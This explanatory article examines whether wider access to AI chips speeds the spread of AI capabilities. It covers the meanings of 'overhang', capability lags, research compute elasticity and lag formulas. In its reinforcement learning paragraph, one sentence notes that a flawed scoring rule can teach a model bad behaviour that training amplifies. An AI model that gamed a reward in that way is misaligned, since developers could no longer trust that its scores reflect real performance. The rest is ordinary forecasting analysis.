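# Compute overhang and chip diffusion: does wider access to advanced chips speed the spread of AI capabilities?

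## What are compute overhang and chip diffusion?

Chip diffusion is the spread of advanced AI chips, owned or rented, to more developers and countries. A compute overhang is existing computing capacity that nobody yet uses for the strongest AI, so AI capabilities or their use could rise quickly once that capacity is put to work. Both terms are used in the forecast that when advanced chips reach more developers, those developers will produce new models faster, the ones behind will catch up sooner, competition will intensify, and capabilities will go from first demonstration to everyday use in less time. With an overhang, the chips would accumulate first, and these effects would come later and closer together.

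### Chips, compute and the measurement of capability

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), a study of unequal access to computing in AI research, describes a long period before accelerators when researchers all worked on the same general-purpose machines. Moore's law, the rough doubling of available computing every two years, improved everyone's machines at the same rate. After 2012 the field moved to specialised hardware, large firms began investing in their own, and some research groups gained an advantage over others. Chip diffusion mattered little before then, because everyone used the same computers and nobody had a hardware lead.

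"Compute" means computing power, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, and inference compute is the computing used to run the finished model for its users. Many AI chips can do either job, so running a popular product leaves fewer chips for the next training run.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. It accounts for improvements in methods, which a raw count of operations misses. If a new method reaches a given performance with a quarter of the operations, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with that method amounts to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, by the old method's standard. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, applies the same idea to the whole stock of chips, whose effective size can grow through more hardware, better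 hardware or better software. A better algorithm raises what every installed chip can do, so it can create spare capacity without any new purchases, while a better chip design helps only those who buy the new chips.

Knowledge and trained models can spread as well as chips. Knowledge diffusion is the spread of methods and model outputs from leading developers to others, for instance through published papers or through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its users benefit from the developer's training compute and need only enough inference compute to run it. A country can gain capability by these routes even if it loses access to chips, and a company can have many accelerators but lack the knowledge to use them. This is the main difficulty in testing the claim that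 wider access to chips speeds the spread of AI capabilities, because the spread of a capability is not, by itself, evidence that chips caused it.

Measuring how far AI capabilities have spread requires a common scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method borrows from item response theory, which Epoch AI says examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. A model earns a higher score by doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of software task that a model could complete. One weakness of the index is that developers can tune a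 model to the tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the true gap between open and proprietary models is wider than the scores indicate.

### The meanings of "overhang"

An early version of the idea concerned software that arrives late. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a forecast by several well-known AI researchers that processors more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within decades and that the software would follow within about two decades of that. Those researchers concluded that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics usually dispute the step from hardware to software, because people can have a fast machine without knowing how to program it. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about the same work, Sandberg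 asked what would follow if the critics were right.

If hardware is the constraint, the first human-level AI will run on something close to the largest machine its builders can afford. They will have little capacity left for more copies, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the constraint, hardware will keep improving past the necessary level while researchers are stuck. When they succeed, they can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions. Sandberg concluded that a late breakthrough would be more abrupt than an early one, and that pessimists about software should therefore expect abrupt change. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) described the same scenario, in which AI systems are copied across the world's hardware until they outnumber people, and called it "computing overhang".

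*Hardware overhang*, a reference page from the forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time developers have the software. This meaning could fairly be called "deployment overhang", since the spare chips run a system that already works. The number of copies a given stock of chips could run can be calculated from the compute each copy needs for inference. The page also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI is costly and stays rare.

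Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes another use for spare hardware, which is to make the system itself more capable. Bostrom modelled the growth of machine intelligence as the effort applied to it divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of getting further improvement from that effort. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists hardware among the inputs whose recalcitrance might be low, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. In the current form of this idea, there is an overhang, here called a "training overhang", to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

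An obvious objection to the idea of a compute overhang is that somebody would already have bought the hardware. Readers in that group raised it at once, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* develops it further. It argues that any promising AI would already be running near the limit of the hardware its developers could plausibly get, so an overhang requires researchers who pass up profit. One reader suggested that AI systems below some level cannot use the extra resources at all and then suddenly can, but that sudden change would itself need explaining. The objection seems strong against a training overhang among rich, competing developers. It has less force against a deployment overhang, because nobody can run copies of a system that does not exist yet. It does not apply where something other than choice keeps developers from the chips, such as a lack of money, an export rule or an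 agreed pause.

*Computing Overhang*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, uses the term in another sense, for a situation where new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. It cites a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. In this "algorithmic overhang", every chip may already be in use, but inefficiently. The asymmetry in *GATE* explains why the gains could come quickly, since one better method applies to the whole installed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a related possibility, in which AI systems find the better methods and each improvement speeds up the search for the next.

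These meanings can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, would be easier to make safe if the "takeoff" from the first AGI to more powerful successors were slower. He wrote that reaching AGI sooner would probably slow the takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". This argument works if the phrase means a deployment overhang, because the sooner AGI comes, the fewer cheap chips there are to run it on. But reaching AGI sooner would mean a larger training overhang, since developers would not yet have pushed training runs as far as their budgets allow. Critics later added a simpler complaint, that Altman was trying to raise money for chip manufacturing, which would increase the stock of compute.

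Confusions like this have led some forecasters to propose dropping the word, or at least never using it without a definition. Informal questioning had turned up several definitions, the most common being that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. That definition is empty unless it specifies the methods, because sufficiently good methods would need very little hardware. These forecasters preferred the training definition, and wanted it to refer to the hardware a developer could obtain, since the world's total supply is of little use to any one laboratory. Others defended the algorithmic sense, arguing that people may be one or two easy insights away from building AGI on far less compute than today's largest runs use, and that the chance of this matters even if nobody can measure it. Both sides have a point, and most of the dispute is settled once people say which overhang they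 mean.

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses a similar phrase, "capability overhang", for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries actually get from them. Here the unused resource is AI capability rather than compute.

Overhang and diffusion are connected by the question of who can use the spare capacity. According to *Superintelligence 27*, another summary from the same reading group, Bostrom's book held that more hardware would give small projects a better chance of competing with large ones. Bostrom considered this a danger because small projects are less likely to be careful about safety. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) raises the same concern and considers having large, well-funded teams, which are visible to inspectors, spend heavily to stay at the hardware frontier. The paper says this might also speed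 up AI development. Both arguments assume that abundant computing favours small projects, which is disputed.

### Lags and intervals

A leader is the first developer to reach a capability, and a follower is one that reaches it later. The capability lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Epoch AI scores at 157.3 on the ECI. The first model to pass that score was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March with a score of 158.6, so Kimi K3's lag on its release was a little over four months. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The low end would put the lag at about seven months, and the high end at under three.

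Catch-up time is how long a follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. It depends on the follower's future pace, whereas the lag depends on the leader's past pace. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, about five points above it. The frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. If the leaders had stopped that day and Moonshot had continued at that rate, it would have drawn level in about four and a half months. At half the rate, it would have needed nearly nine. A follower with plenty of chips and published methods to follow might move faster than the leader ever did, so a long lag can go with a short catch-up time. A short lag can also go with a long catch-up time if the follower has relied on copied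 methods and lacks the chips to go further.

Besides the distance between developers, the claim concerns two intervals. The first is the time from one capability milestone to the next. At 14 points a year, a five-point step on the ECI takes a little over four months; at the six points a year that Epoch AI finds for models without the reasoning technique, it takes ten. The second is the time from a milestone to wide deployment, when large numbers of people or firms use the capability routinely. More chips could shorten either interval without changing the other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of AI systems that improve AI, distinguishes the two effects. In the model, physical compute limits which capabilities developers can deploy, so a capability may exist in software before the hardware to run it is available. Compute can also speed up the improvement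 process, for example by shortening development cycles.

### The claim as a chain

The claim has four links: more chips shorten development cycles, shorter cycles reduce capability lags, smaller lags strengthen competition, and stronger competition brings earlier wide use. Any link can fail while the others hold. Early wide use can also happen without chip diffusion, as when a leading developer releases its model's weights.

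A development cycle is the time a developer takes to get from one model to a better one. Chips should shorten it because researchers test ideas by running them. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) observes that better hardware allows more experiments, and a wider range of them, in a given time. This link would be in doubt if developers whose chip supply had multiplied improved their models no faster than before, or if most advances came from ideas that take little compute to find. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) offers some evidence of such advances. In its experiments on small language models, innovations that help at every scale gave a combined gain equivalent to using up to 3.5 times the training compute. But the models were tiny by commercial standards, and a method that works on a few chips may have taken many chips to discover. Sandberg's 2010 post raises a more basic objection, that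 ten thousand people researching for one year probably cannot beat a thousand researching for ten, because each experiment has to wait for the results of the one before. If AI research is like that, extra chips shorten only the part of the wait spent on computing.

Shorter cycles do not necessarily shorten lags, because leaders buy chips too, and a lag shrinks only if followers speed up by more than leaders do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an "access effect", in which falling costs let more developers reach a given performance, from a "performance effect", in which the same falling costs let every developer, including the richest, reach a higher one. Lags that held steady or grew while chips became cheaper and more widespread would therefore be evidence against the link. So would lags that shrank just as much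 where chips had not spread. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) describes how this could happen. Each additional dollar of training compute buys less improvement than the last, so models trained on modest budgets gradually approach the best ones. Since wider access to chips and diminishing returns could both narrow the gap, only a comparison between followers who gained chips and followers who did not can distinguish the two explanations.

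The claim that smaller lags strengthen competition is about business and politics. If it is true, a leader with a rival four months behind should cut prices further, release models sooner or spend more than a leader with a rival two years behind. The claim would be weaker if the leader kept prices steady and didn't speed up releases as the gap closed. It would also be weaker if developers competed fiercely when their relative positions had barely changed, since that would suggest that money or customer demand was driving the competition.

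The last step is earlier use, and evidence against it would be a capability that many developers offer cheaply but few people use. OpenAI claims that something like this already exists and calls it a "capability overhang". In its usage data, a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing as a typical user, which suggests that habits and skills limit use even among people who have the same product. But OpenAI sells access to AI and has an interest in telling people that they underuse it, and the ratio doesn't measure how much useful work the lighter users are missing. The same document also lists access to compute among the remedies, so OpenAI doesn't attribute the gap to habit alone. If habit nevertheless explains most of the gap, more chips and more competitors would do little to bring wide use forward.

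## How do more chips shorten a development cycle?

Extra chips speed up some stages of a development cycle much more than others. A cycle starts with an idea, such as a new way of filtering the training text or a change to the model's internal design. Researchers write the code, train one small model with the change and another without it, and compare the two. Each test needs few chips, so a developer with a large cluster can run hundreds at once, and adding chips shortens the wait to run more. But more chips do little to speed up finding bugs or deciding what to try next.

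Researchers then run scaling tests on promising ideas, repeating the comparison at larger and larger sizes to see whether the gain holds. The gain often disappears. Epoch AI, in a review of software progress, quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." These tests depend heavily on chips because each one is a sizeable training run, which hiring more staff can't replace.

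The main training run, or pretraining, comes next, and in it the model learns from a very large body of text. Its length depends mostly on chips, but it can't start until the data is ready. That condition matters, since Epoch AI thinks better data may explain much of the recent fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Some of the data work requires chips, as when one model writes training text for another, and some requires people to select and check material.

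Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The attempts use chips, but people have to build and debug the tasks and scoring rules, which developers call environments. Anthropic runs thousands of environments, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and a scoring flaw in even one can teach the model bad behaviour that further training amplifies.

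A developer can also repeat this stage without repeating the main run. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before RL begins (lower is better). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which came out between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of about 0.279. But their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5, according to 机器之心. The equal losses suggest, but don't prove, that the three models shared one pretrained base. If they did, Anthropic completed two cycles in eight months without repeating the main run.

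Evaluation and safety testing use some chips, but people have to interpret the results, and some delays are deliberate. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and more chips would not shorten a delay like that. Finally, the developer has to serve the model to its users, and if it is short of inference compute, it must either ration the product or slow the next cycle.

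### The length of a training run

For the main run, the effect of extra chips is a matter of division:

duration = chip-hours ÷ number of chips

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its model DeepSeek-V3 in 2.788 million chip-hours, a figure that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* uses in a case study. It used Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The run takes about 1,361 hours, or 57 days, on 2,048 of these chips. It would take about 340 hours, or 14 days, on 8,192 chips if four times as many chips did exactly four times as much work per hour.

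Four times as many chips wouldn't cut training time to a quarter, mainly because the chips have to exchange results at every step, which tends to take a larger share of the time as the cluster grows. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has separate sections on making communication between machines efficient and on overlapping it with computation, so that chips keep calculating while data moves. Training is also sequential. The model processes a batch of text, adjusts its parameters and only then takes the next batch. If more chips share the same batch, each has less to compute between exchanges. A larger batch keeps them busy, but past a certain size it adds little to the model's improvement per step. Breakdowns also waste time, since one failed chip can stop the whole run and a cluster four times the size has about four times as many failures.

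Suppose these losses leave the larger cluster 70 per cent as efficient, per chip, as the smaller one. The run then takes 20 days. If the whole cycle lasted six months and the other stages stayed the same, quadrupling the chips would shorten it by 37 days, or about a fifth.

Developers can also use the extra chips to train a better model in the same 57 days. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) cites Amodei's remark that companies put their gains in cost efficiency entirely into training smarter models, as far as their money allows. A developer who does the same with new chips will not release models more often, but each release will be a bigger improvement, so the time between capability milestones will still fall.

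### Research compute

Extra chips probably shorten a development cycle more through experiments than through the final training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can copy some of what the leaders have already discovered.

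Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL need so much of it. Algorithmic progress therefore depends partly on chips.

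How much more chips speed up research depends on the research elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of research rises when research compute rises by one per cent. If the elasticity is constant, multiplying research compute by k multiplies the pace by k raised to the power of the elasticity. At an elasticity of one half, doubling the pace takes four times the compute, and tripling it takes nine times. At the same elasticity, a developer that loses three quarters of its research compute slows to half its previous pace.

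Estimates of the real value rest on thin evidence. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Quadrupling compute raises the pace by a factor of about 1.9. Doubling labour alone raises it by a factor of about 1.5, because the additional researchers share the same chips. Another estimate, based on OpenAI, gives researchers a weight of about 0.67 and compute the remaining 0.33. If the pace rises in proportion to the two inputs combined, four times the compute then makes research about 1.6 times as fast. Only the labs could run the most direct test, which is to give some research teams four times as many chips as others and compare their progress.

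Using fixed exponents also means making an assumption about how easily chips and researchers can replace each other. If they are good substitutes, a lab with few chips can compensate by hiring talented researchers. If they are complements, more of one is of little use once the other runs short, and no single elasticity applies to every lab. The elasticity would be high for a lab whose researchers wait weeks for chips and close to zero for a lab with more chips than its researchers have ideas to test. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this question in 2025 using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, compute and researchers were substitutes. They were complements in a second model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier models and hence of the experiments needed to improve them. The answer therefore depends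 on how big an experiment has to be before researchers can learn anything useful from it, which the data didn't settle.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

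Tadepalli objects that research compute probably grew too. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, which gives the company a strong incentive to buy more chips. Allowing for this brings the share due to AI below half. The objection is plausible, but it is based on Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders can't easily check what the company did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic has since proposed that labs make measures of their compute allocation public, which could eventually help outsiders check.

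Other inputs can hold back a gain in labour. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments need compute as well as engineers. For the elasticity, a third to a half seems a reasonable guess, though the evidence doesn't rule out values well outside that range.

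### Compute growth and the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect compute to a measure of capability that METR developed. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, while the compute that developers used for research and training also grew at a steady rate. The derivation begins with

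Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so that A × C is effective compute. F can be almost any smooth function. The algorithms improve according to a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how strongly experiments speed up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, then

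growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by one per cent. Since the horizon and compute had both grown steadily, Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε is constant. The growth of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth of compute, and if one halves, so does the other.

In this model, a single large delivery of chips speeds up research only temporarily, an effect that a simple elasticity does not capture. Suppose a developer's experimental compute suddenly quadruples and then grows at its old rate. Research speeds up at once, but the developer soon uses up the easier ideas, and within months the pace begins to fall back towards its earlier level. The developer keeps the extra progress, but permanently shorter cycles would require a supply of chips that keeps growing faster than before.

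As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where algorithms stay roughly the same while compute varies. Time horizon rose nearly linearly with training compute on logarithmic scales. A single slope shared by all 30 data points explained about 91 per cent of the variation left after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. The line flattened somewhat at the top, but less so after a correction for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider evidence from two model families decisive. Because the test holds algorithms roughly fixed, it also concerns only ε and can't show whether more experiments lead to better algorithms, which is the part of the model that matters most for development cycles.

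The forecasts are still sensitive to compute. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, the model predicts that AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued.

Two assumptions are somewhat doubtful. The first is that experimental compute is the only input to research, which rules out any acceleration from AI systems doing researchers' work. Including human researchers as an input changes the result little, since halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent. The second is that the time horizon grows at a steady rate. A seven-month doubling time is growth of a little over three times a year, but according to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, the more recent rate is about ten times a year, a doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and should fall once RL takes up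 a sizeable part of compute spending. If developers had been moving compute into RL from a low starting point, capability could speed up for a while without a matching change in total compute, which a law based only on total compute would not capture.

### Innovations that need scale

A developer with few chips may miss ideas that work only in large training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* divides innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm until the training run is large. The experiments used nanoGPT, a small public version of OpenAI's GPT-2 design, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters. For each method, the researchers calculated a compute-equivalent gain. They trained an unmodified model for 50,000 steps, measured how well it predicted text, and counted the steps the modified model needed to do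 equally well. A gain of 2 means the modified model needed half as many steps, and a gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | What it changes | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps signals inside the network in a stable range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode the order of words | 1.87 | 1.35 |
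| Both, with FlashAttention | Adds a faster way to do the same attention arithmetic | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when relating words to one another | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Relates each word to only some of the others | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query and sparse attention went from harmful to nearly neutral as the model grew, as expected of compute-dependent methods, but the models never got large enough for either method to save training compute. (When a method did worse than the unmodified model throughout, the gain compares the two at the modified model's best result.) The very large gains in the paper, such as 20 to 50 times for the transformer, the design behind modern language models, come from earlier publications. In the table, the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in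 size, which gives some reason to doubt that they are independent of compute. Two sizes are too few to show whether the gain would level off or keep falling.

Josephson, a co-author of the study, estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain from algorithms. Epoch AI's review describes experiments that also suggest gains from better algorithms can grow with compute. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the two curves to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, most of it from the transformer and from a later change in how developers balance a model's size against its data. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so that figure relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

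Over a single development cycle, scale may matter much less than these totals suggest. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the new methods look about three times as efficient. If the company tries the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, they might still be 2.5 times as efficient. Most of the year's efficiency gain would then have been available without a larger training run. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the real figures, which would show whether the example is realistic.

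Developers would also need to discover such methods at a modest scale. Davidson had earlier argued that they can, by extrapolating from small experiments. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than an independent researcher can get. Both can be right, since an experiment a hundredth the size of a frontier run may be informative but still too big for most people who want to run it. If so, chips help most when they first let a developer run experiments of this size. Additional chips mainly let the developer run more of them.

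### Does scarcity breed efficiency?

DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example for people who think a shortage of chips makes developers more inventive. Training it took 2.788 million chip-hours, about an eleventh of the 30.84 million used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which ran on better chips and, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek saved chip time with a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the model for each piece of text, along with a more efficient form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic.

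Epoch AI describes how scarcity could give a lab more reason to try risky ideas for saving compute, because it can't afford a bigger run. A lab preparing an enormous run has more to lose if a new method fails, so it may prefer a method it already trusts.

The DeepSeek comparison doesn't isolate that effect, though. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, which is Epoch AI's very uncertain best guess, those five months alone would reduce it by a factor of about 2.6. Llama 3.1 405B also used a conventional design that activates the whole model for every token, so some of the gap reflects Meta's choices. And the chip-hours cover only DeepSeek's final training run, while the elasticity argument is mostly about the experiments before such a run. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the bans on shipping advanced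 chips, never money, were the company's problem.

Epoch AI points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. Those companies also had more money for talent, so chips may not fully explain their success, but their record makes it hard to believe that a shortage of chips is an advantage overall. If it were, a rich lab could get the same advantage by limiting a few of its teams to a small number of chips and using the rest to scale up whatever those teams found.

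A weaker version of the objection is more convincing. Developers who are short of chips put more effort into methods that save compute and less into those that need a lot of it. They therefore lose less speed than one would predict from their chip count alone, which is one reason to expect a research elasticity below one.

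## Does cheaper or wider computing help followers more than leaders?

Falling chip prices and better training methods help leaders as well as followers. Pilz and colleagues modeled how these gains affect the gap between them.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues divide the path from money to performance into two steps. A developer spends a sum i on training. Hardware price performance, f_h, determines how many operations the money buys, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, determines how well a model trained with that many operations performs. Performance is therefore

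p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

where f_c is compute efficiency, the model performance that a given sum spent on training compute buys. "Performance" here means something directly measurable, such as accuracy on the task the model was trained for. Capabilities are the useful things a model can do, and they sometimes appear abruptly while performance rises smoothly.

Better hardware and algorithms have quickly cut the cost of training a model to a given accuracy. The price performance of AI accelerators doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Every nine months from 2012 to 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Training a classifier to that accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

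A student with $5 could therefore train a classifier in 2021 that they could not have afforded four years earlier, which is the access effect. Someone who still had $1,000 could train a much better model than before, which is the performance effect. The same improvement in compute efficiency causes both effects, so they occur together unless something stops the richer developer from using the gain.

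Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, each of whom spends a fixed amount every year. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level, which none of the three can reach initially. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there first, then the company and finally the individual. By then all three have access to the capability, but the large investor is far beyond X and their models still rank in the same order.

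Leaders lose their advantage over followers if useful performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer has almost nothing left to gain, while poorer ones can still catch up. Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that without a ceiling, leaders may advance faster than poorer groups can follow.

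### A formula for the lag

A simple version of the model also gives the length of the lag. Suppose the leader has k times as much compute as the follower, neither amount changes, and better methods multiply what each operation achieves by g every year. After t years, effective compute is

leader: C × g^t

follower: (C ÷ k) × g^t

The follower matches the model that the leader had at the start when g^t = k, so

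lag = ln k ÷ ln g

in years. A realistic value for k is 10, since Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. For g, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate about 6. The lag is then 2.30 ÷ 1.79 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. If the follower triples its chips, k falls to 3.3 and the lag to about 8 months. If the leader triples its chips as well, the lag stays at 15 months.

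Because the formula uses logarithms, tripling a follower's chips shortens its lag by a little over seven months, whatever the starting gap. A developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute would be 46 months behind, and tripling its chips would reduce that to 39. Each further seven-month reduction takes three times as many chips as the one before.

The estimate of g is shaky. Ho and colleagues took three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and measured how much capability rose with compute. They then attributed any improvement in frontier models that compute could not explain to better algorithms and data. The Llama 2 family implies a gain of about 4 times a year and the Llama 3.1 family about 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects some lower figures, including Epoch AI's estimate that the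 required compute halves every eight months (a gain of 2.8 times a year) and Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Lag with a tenth of the leader's compute | Lag after the follower triples its chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 27 months | 14 months |
| 4 | 20 months | 10 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 50 | 7 months | 4 months |

If g were 1, methods would never improve, so the follower would never match even the leader's old models. Fast progress shortens the lag but does not improve the follower's relative position. The follower in the bottom row still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

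The least realistic assumption is that compute stays constant. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. If the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's, the ratio stays at ten but the lag gets shorter, because both soon have far more compute than the leader's old models needed. On Ho and colleagues' scale, frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year and a tenfold difference in compute accounts for about 0.39 units, which makes the lag a little over eight months. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, though distillation also affects that figure and the match may be a coincidence.

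A follower whose compute doesn't grow falls further behind a leader whose compute does. If g is 6 and the leader triples its compute every year, the lag grows by about four and a half months a year.

### When methods are not shared equally

The formula also assumes that everyone gets new methods at the same time. If the leader has a secret method that triples what it gets from each operation, a tenfold gap in compute becomes a thirtyfold gap in effective compute, and the lag rises from 15 months to 23.

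In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how far each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, depended on its training compute, its release date and the company that made it. For the highest-scoring models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Methods that spread across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 in under two years.

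Companies' own methods mattered more for smaller models. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. But two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40, so a company's average is a poor guide to its next model. Some of the advantage may come from training that particularly suits academic tests.

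Secret methods seem to contribute little to reaching the frontier, but they matter a lot for reproducing an older capability with less compute, which is what followers are usually trying to do. Among major developers, the compute needed for a fairly low score on the test fell fiftyfold, and private methods contributed about as much to that drop as shared ones. A follower with good methods of its own can therefore do better than the formula predicts, while one that has to wait for others to publish will do worse.

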